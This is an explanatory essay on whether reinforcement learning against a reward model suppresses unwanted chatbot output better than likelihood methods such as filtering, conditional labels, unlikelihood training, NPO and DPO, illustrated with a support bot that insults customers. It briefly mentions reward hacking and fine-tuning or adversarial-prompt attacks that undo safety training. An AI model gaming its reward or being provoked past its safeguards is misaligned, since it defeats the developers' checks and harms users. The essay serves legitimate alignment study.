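# Suppressing unwanted text with a reward model: does reinforcement learning give more control than likelihood training?

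## What does it mean to train a text generator against an output?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and it can then reproduce whatever that collection contains, including abuse and falsehoods. Anyone who offers such a model to customers therefore has to make some of its outputs less likely, and two broad kinds of training can do this. Likelihood training adjusts the model's probabilities on a fixed set of texts, usually by raising the probability of each one. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses text that the model itself produces. A scoring function rates each piece, and training shifts probability towards the pieces that scored above average. For language models, the scoring function is often a reward model, which is a separate model trained on human or AI judgements to score text numerically.

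Surveys and textbooks often say that RL gives developers more control over a generator's output than likelihood training does. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how both methods work and a more precise definition of "control" than usual.

### Tokens, likelihood and imitation

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which *Definitions*, an appendix to a textbook on training language models, writes for a text of T tokens in a form equivalent to this:

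P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

In notation such as P(reply | prompt), the bar means "given". If a model starts its reply with "Happy" with probability 0.5, then adds "to" with probability 0.9 and "help" with probability 0.8, the three-word reply has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Each further token multiplies this by a number no greater than one, so any particular long reply is very improbable. The 1% in a statement such as "the model insults people 1% of the time" is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that count as insults.

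In a small example, a company runs a support bot, and a rude customer writes in. The bot's reply is polite with probability 0.60, curt with probability 0.30, sarcastic with probability 0.09 and insulting with probability 0.01. Each kind of reply covers many wordings, but treating it as a single text loses nothing here. The company wants to suppress the insult. Suppression means a measured fall in how often a model produces a given kind of output.

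Those four numbers could easily have come from maximum likelihood, the standard form of likelihood training. The method looks for the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, written θ) under which the training data are as probable as possible. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so in practice the optimiser works with logarithms and minimises the loss that *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) sets out:

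L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the response paired with it in the data, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that response. Suppose the data hold 100 logged replies from human agents to rude customers: 60 polite, 30 curt, 9 sarcastic and one insult. If p₁ to p₄ are the model's probabilities for these four kinds of reply, the loss is −(60 log p₁ + 30 log p₂ + 9 log p₃ + log p₄). Since the probabilities must sum to one, the loss is lowest when they equal 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A model that fits the log perfectly therefore insults one rude customer in a hundred, the same rate as in the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Cao, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes maximum likelihood as reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distribution and that of the data. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution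 is from another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to an already trained model, using example responses. Developers steer the model by choosing these examples. They can leave out the agent's insult, or keep it and mark it as a negative example, which training should make less likely.

### Scores in place of examples

RL came to language models from other fields, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the roots of the approach to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In RL terms, the text generator is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. In each round of training, the policy generates one or more replies to a prompt. These are called on-policy samples because the current version of the model wrote them. The reward model scores each reply. The algorithm then subtracts an average score and adjusts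 the parameters so that replies above the average become more likely and replies below it less likely.

A reward model is used because having people rate every sample would be too slow and expensive, and their absolute ratings are noisy. In *Lecture 7*, from a Stanford course on language processing, Yang shows a summary of an earthquake report that might get a 3.2 as easily as a 6.6. Comparisons between two texts can be more reliable, so annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. Its loss for each pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where r is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the rejected reply scores higher. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that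 no annotator has seen.

Suppose it gives the support bot's four replies the scores below.

| Reply | Probability | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.60 | 1.0 | +0.26 |
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.24 |
| Sarcastic | 0.09 | 0.0 | −0.74 |
| Insult | 0.01 | −1.0 | −1.74 |

Weighting each score by its probability gives an average of 0.74. For a sampled reply y, the basic policy-gradient update is

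change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

where R is the reply's score and b is the average, or "baseline". The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that reply more likely. The bracket sets how far to go, and whether to go forwards or backwards. A sampled insult produces a large step backwards.

The curt reply in the table has a positive score, but training on a sample of it lowers its probability because the bot's average score is higher. If that average were not subtracted, each sampled curt reply would gain a little probability, but the more frequent polite replies would gain more. Since probabilities must sum to one, curt replies would still become less likely over many samples. Lambert gives the general result that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged and reduces the noise from estimating it on a small batch.

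Yang derives the formula by rewriting the gradient of the average score as an average, over the policy's own samples, of each score times ∇ log π. Computing this takes the value of each score but not its derivative, so the score can come from almost anything, including a neural network, a count of banned words or a person pressing a button.

Left alone, a policy can drift a long way in pursuit of a higher score. Lambert warns that these methods can change a model too much relative to the strong general model it started as. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy from before RL, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. With this KL penalty, the quantity that training maximises becomes

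R = r − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. If training lifts the polite reply from 0.60 to 0.90, every polite reply then costs β × log 1.5, or about 0.41β. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the cost equals β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A large β keeps the bot close to where it began, with its good and bad habits alike. A small β gives it room to change and also more room for reward hacking, which means gaining a high score without the behaviour the score was meant to measure. The penalty is not universal. Lambert notes that it has become less common as developers have moved to training models for reasoning, where many switch it off entirely.

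Two refinements of the basic update are common. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) computes the ratio of each reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and clips this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 to limit how far one batch of samples can move the policy. It also trains an additional model to estimate how good each token was. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces that model by drawing several replies to the same prompt and scoring each against the others.

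### Where the claim comes from

Much of the case for RL in this field starts from the gap between imitating a data set and giving users what they want. Cao and colleagues observe that users want generated text to resemble the training data and also to be diverse, coherent, human-like and morally acceptable. They write that maximum likelihood "cannot satisfy all the requirements that a user might expect", whereas a designer can build a reward around any of them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, a separate survey with the same main title, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) argue that ordinary generative training falls short because some aims are hard to express as a loss function and carefully designed data sets are expensive.

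Both surveys draw on experiments that gave unwanted output a numerical score. Cao and colleagues describe a dialogue system whose designers listed dull replies, such as "I don't know what you are talking about", and rewarded the system for turns unlikely to prompt one. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite work from 2021 that counted repeated four-token sequences in the generated text and used RL to reduce them. Such a count has no gradient, so a designer cannot add it directly to a likelihood loss, but RL can use it as a reward. Franceschelli and Musolesi write that combining such rewards with likelihood training helps a model learn "both how to write and how not to write".

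Yang's lecture criticises likelihood training for penalising all token-level mistakes equally. If the training text reads "Avatar is a fantasy TV show", a model that favours "adventure" over "fantasy" has made a smaller mistake than one that favours "musical", but the loss depends only on the probability of the correct word. Similarly, when the training example has a polite reply, a support bot that gives politeness a probability of 0.60 incurs a loss of −log 0.60, whether the remaining 0.40 consists of curt replies or of insults. The reward model in the table scores curt replies and insults differently.

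In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that a learned reward model gives the designer much more flexibility and "control over the final results", but makes the implementation more complicated. He is comparing it with classical RL, not likelihood training. In classical RL, the reward is a fixed part of the environment, like the score in a video game.

This is a good argument that a reward can encode an aim such as "never insult the customer, and a curt answer is tolerable" more directly than example replies can. But expressing an aim well doesn't ensure that the model reliably meets it, and there are reasons for doubt in the surveys themselves. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that properties such as harmlessness are hard to quantify, that the people who supply preferences may be biased or disagree, and that users can still prompt an aligned model into unwanted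 behaviour. The claim that needs testing is therefore stronger than the one in the surveys. It is that when developers want a generator to stop producing some kind of output, RL against a reward model gives them more reliable control over that output than likelihood training does.

### Five things "control" can mean

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines controllable generation as producing text that meets preset conditions, such as safety or a given sentiment, while staying fluent, helpful and diverse. One of its examples is a customer-service system that should keep a positive tone even though no user asks for one. This definition gives a company trying to get rid of an insult a starting point, but it doesn't specify how often, for how long or in what circumstances the condition must hold. "Control" may mean any of several things,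 and a method can do well on one and badly on another: a lower average rate of the unwanted output, a lower rate of its worst forms, little loss of other abilities, suppression that persists under later training, or suppression that extends to new prompts.

The average rate is the easiest to measure. The company sends the bot many rude messages, counts the insults in its replies and compares the count with the one before training. A fall in the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 is a tenfold suppression.

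An average can hide the outputs that matter most. Suppose that the insult rate of 0.01 consists of 0.0099 for mild abuse and 0.0001 for threats of violence. A million rude messages would then produce 9,900 mild insults and 100 threats. Training that removes nine tenths of the mild abuse but none of the threats reduces the total by 89%, from 10,000 to 1,090, yet the bot still threatens 100 customers. A company worried about lawsuits would rather eliminate the threats, even if every mild insult remained.

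Suppression is also easy if nothing else matters. A bot that answers every message with "I can't answer" never insults anyone, but Liang and colleagues use that reply as an example of avoiding harm without offering constructive advice. Less extreme damage is harder to spot, since a bot might become politer but worse at working out a refund. Some of the better evidence for RL concerns this sense of control, keeping other abilities intact. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two kinds of training across several data sets, model families and model sizes. Where SFT on self-generated data matched RL's gain on the target task, it caused a significantly larger drop on other tasks. *RL's Razor* (2025) linked such forgetting to the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, and found that on-policy methods reached the same performance on a science question-answering task while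 diverging less from the original. But these experiments measured how well models learned a task, and removing a habit may not follow the same pattern.

Persistence matters because deployed models are usually updated. Six months after the bot's release, the company may fine-tune it again on a new returns policy, using data that contain no insults. The earlier training lowered the probability of insults, but later changes to the same parameters might not keep it low. If the insult rate rises from 0.001 back to 0.01 after the update, the company had control over only the first version.

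Reach concerns how the bot behaves on prompts unlike those used in training. The company may have trained it on angry English messages about late parcels, and then a customer complains in Portuguese, or asks the bot to play a rude shopkeeper in a story. Recent work disputes the view, held by many researchers, that SFT memorises its demonstrations while RL draws out behaviour that generalises. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT can generalise as well as RL when given enough data from a suitable source. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes many of SFT's reported failures to restricted data rather than to the maximum-likelihood objective. If these findings carry over from reasoning to politeness, a company whose bot fails on unfamiliar prompts could wrongly blame SFT when the real cause is that it trained on too narrow a set of complaints.

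## How can likelihood training make an output less likely?

Developers who want to stay with likelihood training can delete the one insult among the support bot's 100 logged replies, or keep it and label it with a warning. They can also train the model to give the insult a low probability, or pair the insult with a better reply and train the model to make the better reply more likely relative to the insult.

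### Removing bad texts

Filtering changes the training data but not the loss. Developers score every text with a classifier, discard the ones that score badly, and train on the rest with ordinary maximum likelihood. With the insult removed, the best fit to the other 99 replies assigns a probability of 60/99 to polite replies, 30/99 to curt ones, 9/99 to sarcastic ones and zero to insults.

In a real network, the probability of a deleted reply doesn't reach zero. The same parameters produce every reply, so the model can still form an insult from words that appear in harmless texts. The loss also has no term for the deleted reply, so it lowers that reply's probability only by raising the probability of other replies.

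Developers mostly filter during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Most use simple rules that drop particular web addresses or explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They rarely rely on filtering alone. For example, Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the corpus, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They then trained a second copy of the model for safety, with both SFT and RL, and merged what it had learned into the final model.

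Filtering has worked best for keeping knowledge out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked the flagged ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on test questions about the dangerous topics and no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens about the missing subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

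Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents. Deleting an entire article on hydroponic farming to remove one clause about foodborne illness wastes good text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a placeholder and excluded those positions from the loss. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their performance fell slightly in biology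 and not in other subjects.

The results are much weaker, however, for behaviour that takes no specialist knowledge, such as insults. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of it. They then gave every model the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by some fine-tuning on school mathematics. After all this training, the model trained on raw data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained on only the safest texts complied with 43.8%.

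Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. One five-point difference is weak evidence that filtering does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. Adding material worked better than removing it. When the researchers restored the unsafe texts, rewritten to explain the dangers, compliance fell to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request brought it to 25.1%, and essays on why such requests are wrong brought it to 20.0%.

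O'Brien and colleagues tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks any better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but fails for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing anything precise. This is a conjecture, but it fits both sets of results, and if it's right, filtering would do little to prevent the bot's insults.

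A further experiment by Rathi and Radford points the same way. They fine-tuned their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models that had lost individual medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. So ignorance made refusal easier to teach, apparently because the model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text offers no such cue, since its words also turn up in harmless sentences. (Document filtering did badly here: those models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.)

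Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text that users put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A customer can likewise type an insult and ask the bot to repeat it.

### Labelling texts good or bad

Instead of deleting the insult, the company can mark it. Each training text gets a label c, "good" or "bad", and the model learns to predict the text given its label:

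L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(y | x, c)

When the bot is deployed, the software always supplies the "good" label. If the bot fits the labelled log perfectly, its replies under that label are polite, curt and sarcastic in the ratio 60:30:9, the same as with filtering. The advantage over filtering is that the network also trains on the bad text, so it learns what an insult looks like and whatever else can be learned from that text.

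In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared this method with filtering and several other losses, using small models of 124 million parameters. For the toxicity task, they scored each sentence of the pretraining data with a classifier and put a label based on the score in front of the sentence. The average toxicity score of the models' text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with labels. Labelling did about as well as ordinary training on most tests of general ability. Filtering also suppressed unwanted text strongly, but in the other two tasks, which concerned personal data and the style of computer code, it reduced general ability more than any other method.

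Labels helped more when they were present from the start of pretraining. In the task on personal data, the model with labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 (lower is better), against 0.0018 for a model that got them only in the second half. Maini and colleagues found a wider gap with a larger model. They scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages, at 5% of positions, so that the model came to associate the tag with unsafe content. During generation, the software can then drop the half of the candidate continuations that the tag is most likely to follow. Tagging in pretraining, on top of the rewritten texts, refusals and essays, reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%. Tagging only in the fine-tuning of a normally pretrained model left it at about 30%, but that model also lacked the other safety data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The 8% rate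 was the lowest for any of their mixtures, and it was achieved using only likelihood training.

An obvious weakness of the method is that a model that has learned to write insults under the "bad" label can still write them. When Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that provoked bad output, the scores of all their models got worse over ten rounds and did not clearly level off. The method also depends on how accurately the classifier assigns the labels.

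Korbak and colleagues labelled text that people had written. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, labelled the model's own output. Their algorithm repeats three steps. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts. A scoring function rates them, and the algorithm sorts everything collected so far into, say, five equal groups from worst to best, each with its own label. The model then trains on all five groups with the loss

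L = −log π_θ(y | x, r_k) + β × (KL divergence from the reference model, summed over tokens)

where r_k is the label of group k. In the next round the model writes under the best label, so the pool gradually fills with better text.

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, harmless prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and sampled 25 continuations of each. The probability that at least one was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.035, slightly lower than with PPO in the same test. The output became only slightly less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 11.3 to 12.5 when measured with a larger model.

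When the model trained only on the best group, toxicity fell further, to 0.014, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and the variety of the text dropped by nearly half. Simply fine-tuning on one's best examples therefore risks making the text less fluent and less varied. When the original model wrote all the samples and the updated model none, toxicity was 0.183 instead of 0.035, so much of the benefit came from on-policy samples, which the model writes as it is being trained. Lu and colleagues call Quark an RL algorithm, though it has features of both methods, since it uses a likelihood loss on a data set that changes as the model does.

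### Unlikelihood training

The methods so far never tell the model directly to lower a probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a loss that does. For a negative example c, in this case a single token, it is

L = −log(1 − p(c | context))

Unlikelihood training penalizes an unwanted token with the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This loss is near zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches one. Training adds it, with a weight α, to the usual loss on the correct token.

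A network gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The unlikelihood term pushes down the negative token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, p. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a strong push, and one at 0.01 gets almost none. The push weakens as the token becomes less likely, which keeps training stable but makes the method weak against outputs that are already rare, such as the bot's insult.

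Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. In text from their baseline model, trained on Wikipedia articles, 44% of four-token sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human writing. They first penalised every token that had already appeared in the passage, unless it was the actual next token. This reduced duplicates to 28%. They then had the model write continuations and penalised the tokens in any sequence it repeated. After 1,500 of these updates, duplicates fell to 5.8%, or 1.3% with a more thorough search for probable text. Perplexity on real articles rose from 25.6 to 26.7. As with Quark, the largest improvement came when the model trained on its own output.

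Repetition is easy to spot automatically. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) addressed self-contradiction, which takes human judgement to spot. They used pairs of sentences labelled for whether the second contradicted the first. They applied ordinary likelihood training to the consistent pairs and the unlikelihood loss to every token of the contradictions.

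Before this training, the model predicted contradictions more easily than neutral replies, with perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7, probably because a contradiction reuses so many words of the sentence it contradicts. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The model preferred a neutral reply to a contradiction 18% of the time before training and 78% of the time afterwards. Its predictions depended on context, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid certain words. After "I do not like running though", the sentence "I love running" became very improbable and "I despise running" became likely. When the first speaker did like running, the pattern reversed.

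In a more realistic test with whole conversations, the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. These figures were computed on contradictions that somebody else wrote, so they don't measure how often the model's own replies contradict the conversation, which is how a company would judge suppression.

Unlikelihood training works better on some tasks than others. In the comparison by Korbak and colleagues, it made models harder to provoke into toxicity than any other method did, but it badly damaged their ability to predict the last word of a passage. It did little to reduce personal data or poor code style. The labels may be partly responsible. If a classifier marks the whole sentence "you are an idiot" as bad, the loss penalises every token, even though most of the words are harmless. The method is better suited to repetition, because a program can identify exactly which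 tokens are repeats. Even for repetition, adding Quark, which scores the whole text, helped. Lu and colleagues found that 24% of two-token sequences were repeats after unlikelihood training, 40% after Quark and 19% after the two together.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

A cruder method takes the ordinary loss and runs it backwards. Normal training moves the parameters so as to raise log π_θ(y | x), and gradient ascent on a bad text moves them so as to lower it:

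change in θ ∝ −∇ log π_θ(y_bad | x)

Gradient ascent, so called because it climbs the loss instead of descending it, needs only a list of bad texts. Researchers have used it mainly for "unlearning", the attempt to remove the effect of particular texts from a trained model.

The problem is that log π has no lower limit. Cutting the insult's probability p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers log π by as much as cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001. The gradient on the insult's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so it grows slightly as the insult becomes less likely, whereas the unlikelihood gradient shrinks toward zero.

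Those late steps still affect the other replies. Suppose the bot chooses among its four replies with one logit for each. Lowering the log-probability of the insult raises the other three logits in proportion to their current probabilities. With the insult almost gone, each further step raises the logit for "polite" by about 0.60 units and the logit for "curt" by about 0.30, so polite replies become more likely relative to curt ones, which nobody intended. Over many steps, the most likely reply displaces the others. In a real network, the parameters that produce the insult also produce grammar and facts, so a long enough run of gradient ascent ruins the model.

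Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of that name, puts a floor under the loss. It compares the bad text's probability with what it was under the reference model:

L = (2/β) × log(1 + (π_θ(y_bad | x) / π_ref(y_bad | x))^β)

As the bad text becomes improbable, the ratio and the loss both approach zero. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the ratio raised to the power β. The ratio and the weight both start at 1. Once the insult's probability has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ratio is 0.01. The weight is then 0.02 with β = 1 but still 0.77 with β = 0.1, so a small β keeps most of gradient ascent's strength and danger.

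Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a simplified model, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. They also tested NPO on a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about fictional authors. Variants of NPO gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half of its training set, whereas earlier methods had difficulty forgetting even a tenth.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, explain more generally why repeatedly pushing down the probability of stored negative examples goes wrong. They define a text's distance from the current model as D = −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model gives the text. Each push increases D, and they prove that the next push is at least as strong. If a model trains on its own samples, the pushes stop once it rarely produces the insult, but a stored data set includes the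 insult on every pass.

Positive examples pull in the other direction, so the outcome depends on their total weight, p, relative to the total weight of the negative examples, q. If q is smaller than p, training can settle at a stable point somewhat beyond the one that the positive examples alone would give. If they are equal, the model generally keeps drifting, and if q is larger, there is no stable point. Even when q is smaller than p, training can fail to settle, because the stable point has to be a possible set of probabilities. If none of the bot's positive examples is an insult, it would require insults to have a negative probability, so their logit keeps falling for as long as training lasts.

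As a remedy, Huo and colleagues propose giving a negative example its full weight while D is below a threshold, then shrinking the weight exponentially with D beyond it. Training still lowers the example's probability, but more and more slowly.

Their clearest evidence comes from simulated tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a position on a line, where the push on a remote example grows without limit. Removing the remote negative examples prevented collapse, while removing the nearby ones didn't help. With text, the push on a logit has a fixed maximum, so the danger is that it continues indefinitely. In a test on arithmetic puzzles, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 15.7% of puzzles within eight attempts when trained with tapering, against 14.0% when trained on correct answers alone. The gain is small and comes from the best settings in a two-run search, but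 it suggests that negative examples are worth keeping if something limits their effect.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on the same pairs of preferred and rejected replies as a reward model. It skips the reward model and applies the comparison straight to the policy. With y_w for the preferred reply and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

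L = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The two logarithms measure how much each reply's probability has changed since training began, and the loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Leaving out the preferred reply turns this loss into NPO, apart from a constant factor. DPO takes little compute because it doesn't generate or score text during training, and in theory it has the same ideal solution as RL with a KL penalty. Pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin contribute little to the gradient, which limits how much further training pushes them apart.

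But the loss depends only on the ratio of the two replies' probabilities. Suppose "polite" is preferred to "insult" and β is 0.1. If training leaves the polite reply at 0.60 and cuts the insult from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. The loss also falls to 0.58 if training cuts the polite reply to 0.06 and the insult to 0.0001. About 0.94 of the probability then goes to replies outside the pair, which could be curt, sarcastic or threatening without changing the loss.

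Training a model to prefer one text over another can make both less likely, while other text gains probability. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to make Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

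This happens because of how a network scores tokens. It condenses the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each token's logit measures how well that token's own list of numbers matches it. A DPO step moves the hidden state towards the numbers for "No" and away from those for "Never". Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, their lists are similar and most of the movement cancels out. Only the small difference between them remains, and some third word may match that difference better than "No" does. In the refusal experiment, many pairs were two refusals, one slightly better than the other. Training on them pushed the model away from much of what refusals have in common.

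Reusing the same pairs many times also causes problems. In the arithmetic test by Huo and colleagues, a model trained with DPO on a fixed set of right and wrong answers wrote a valid arithmetic expression only 66% of the time, compared with 99% for the tapered method. It also lost some of the skill it had gained in an earlier round of SFT. The experiment doesn't separate displacement from other possible causes, and two rival methods without this particular taper also stayed at 99%.

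Razin and colleagues found that they could predict which pairs would cause the most displacement by comparing the hidden states that the preferred and rejected replies produce. The pairs with the most similar states contributed most, and leaving them out of the training set largely prevented the fall in refusals. For the support bot, a pair that sets a helpful answer about the late parcel against an insult is safer than one that sets a curt reply against a slightly more curt one.

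## How does optimising against a reward model push an output down, and how far?

Unlike DPO, RL trains the policy on scores from a reward model, which is itself trained on the preference pairs. How far RL can lower the probability of an insult therefore depends on how the reward model scores insults relative to other outputs, and on how heavily the developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

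### Turning the behaviour into a score

The simplest scorer is a classifier. People label texts as toxic or harmless, a model learns to predict the labels, and its output becomes the reward. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used Perspective, an existing toxicity detector trained on millions of annotated posts from online platforms. Perspective gives a text a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), and their reward was one minus that score. This needs no new annotation, but the rewards of two replies cannot differ by more than 1, which limits how far training can lower an output's probability under a given KL penalty.

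Reward models for chatbots more often learn from pairs. The usual assumption, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set out in *Safe RLHF*, is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = exp(R(x, y_w)) / [exp(R(x, y_w)) + exp(R(x, y_l))] = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

Here R is the reward model's score. The pairwise loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) is the negative logarithm of this probability. Fitting a reward model is therefore maximum likelihood training on people's choices instead of their texts. In the support bot's table, the polite reply scored 1.0 and the insult −1.0. This gap of 2 means annotators would choose the polite reply over the insult 88% of the time. They would choose it over the curt reply, which scored 0.5, 62% of the time.

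Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt changes nothing, so a score of −1 shows only how a reply compares with other replies to that prompt, not whether it is acceptable. The size of the gap between two scores depends on how consistently annotators choose one reply over the other. If they choose the polite reply over the insult 99 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is log 99, or about 4.6. At 95 times in 100, it is about 2.9. Careless clicking therefore narrows the gap, even if every annotator prefers the polite reply.

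### A separate limit on harm

A single preference score also has to cover everything people care about. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organised answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so an annotator who may pick only one "better" reply has to decide privately how to weigh the two. When annotators ranked helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall ranking.

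Their method, Safe RLHF, trains two models on these rankings: a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. Annotators also mark each reply as harmful or harmless, after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The cost model's loss adds a term for this label,

−log σ(s × C(x, y))

where s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. The term pushes harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it, which gives the cost a fixed zero point that a Bradley–Terry score lacks.

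Training then maximises the average of R while keeping the average of C below a limit. It does this by maximising R − λC. The multiplier λ rises when the policy's average C is above the limit, giving harm more weight, and falls when it is below, giving helpfulness more relative weight.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a small assistant model, adding prompts that researchers had found by attacking the model from the second round on. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. People also rated the final model as more helpful. The researchers then compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones (1 and 2) still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4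 as the judge. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the harm score reduced harm much less, which suggests that the rankings carried information that the harmful-or-harmless labels did not.

However, the limit applies to the average cost. Dai and colleagues first required every reply to have a cost below zero, then relaxed this because RL cannot easily guarantee it. The difference is large for a rare fault. Suppose the cost model gives the bot's insults +1 and all its other replies −1. If 1 in 100 replies is an insult, the average cost is −0.98, so a limit of zero is satisfied before training starts. It would still be satisfied if 49 in 100 were insults. To hold insults to one in a million, the company would have to set the limit at −0.999998, and no learned cost model is accurate to six decimal places. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes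 two later variants that replace the average. HC-RLHF requires a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Finding the faulty sentence

When a reward model scores a whole reply, the algorithm normally attaches the score to the last token, and the update then uses that one score to adjust the probability of every token. A low score for an insult therefore also makes the harmless parts of the reply less likely, as unlikelihood training on a whole sentence does. Harmless sentences also appear in replies that score well, so these errors average out, but this takes thousands of samples.

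Wu and colleagues scored each sentence as the model finished it. The reward for sentence j is

r_j = T(y₁ … y_{j−1}) − T(y₁ … y_j)

where T is Perspective's toxicity score for the text so far. Suppose the bot writes "Sorry about the delay. Only an idiot orders in December. Your parcel arrives on Friday." and the toxicity after each sentence is 0.05, 0.80 and 0.60. Starting from zero, the rewards are −0.05, −0.75 and +0.20, so most of the penalty falls on the second sentence. The third gains a little because it dilutes the insult, which is a quirk of scoring by differences.

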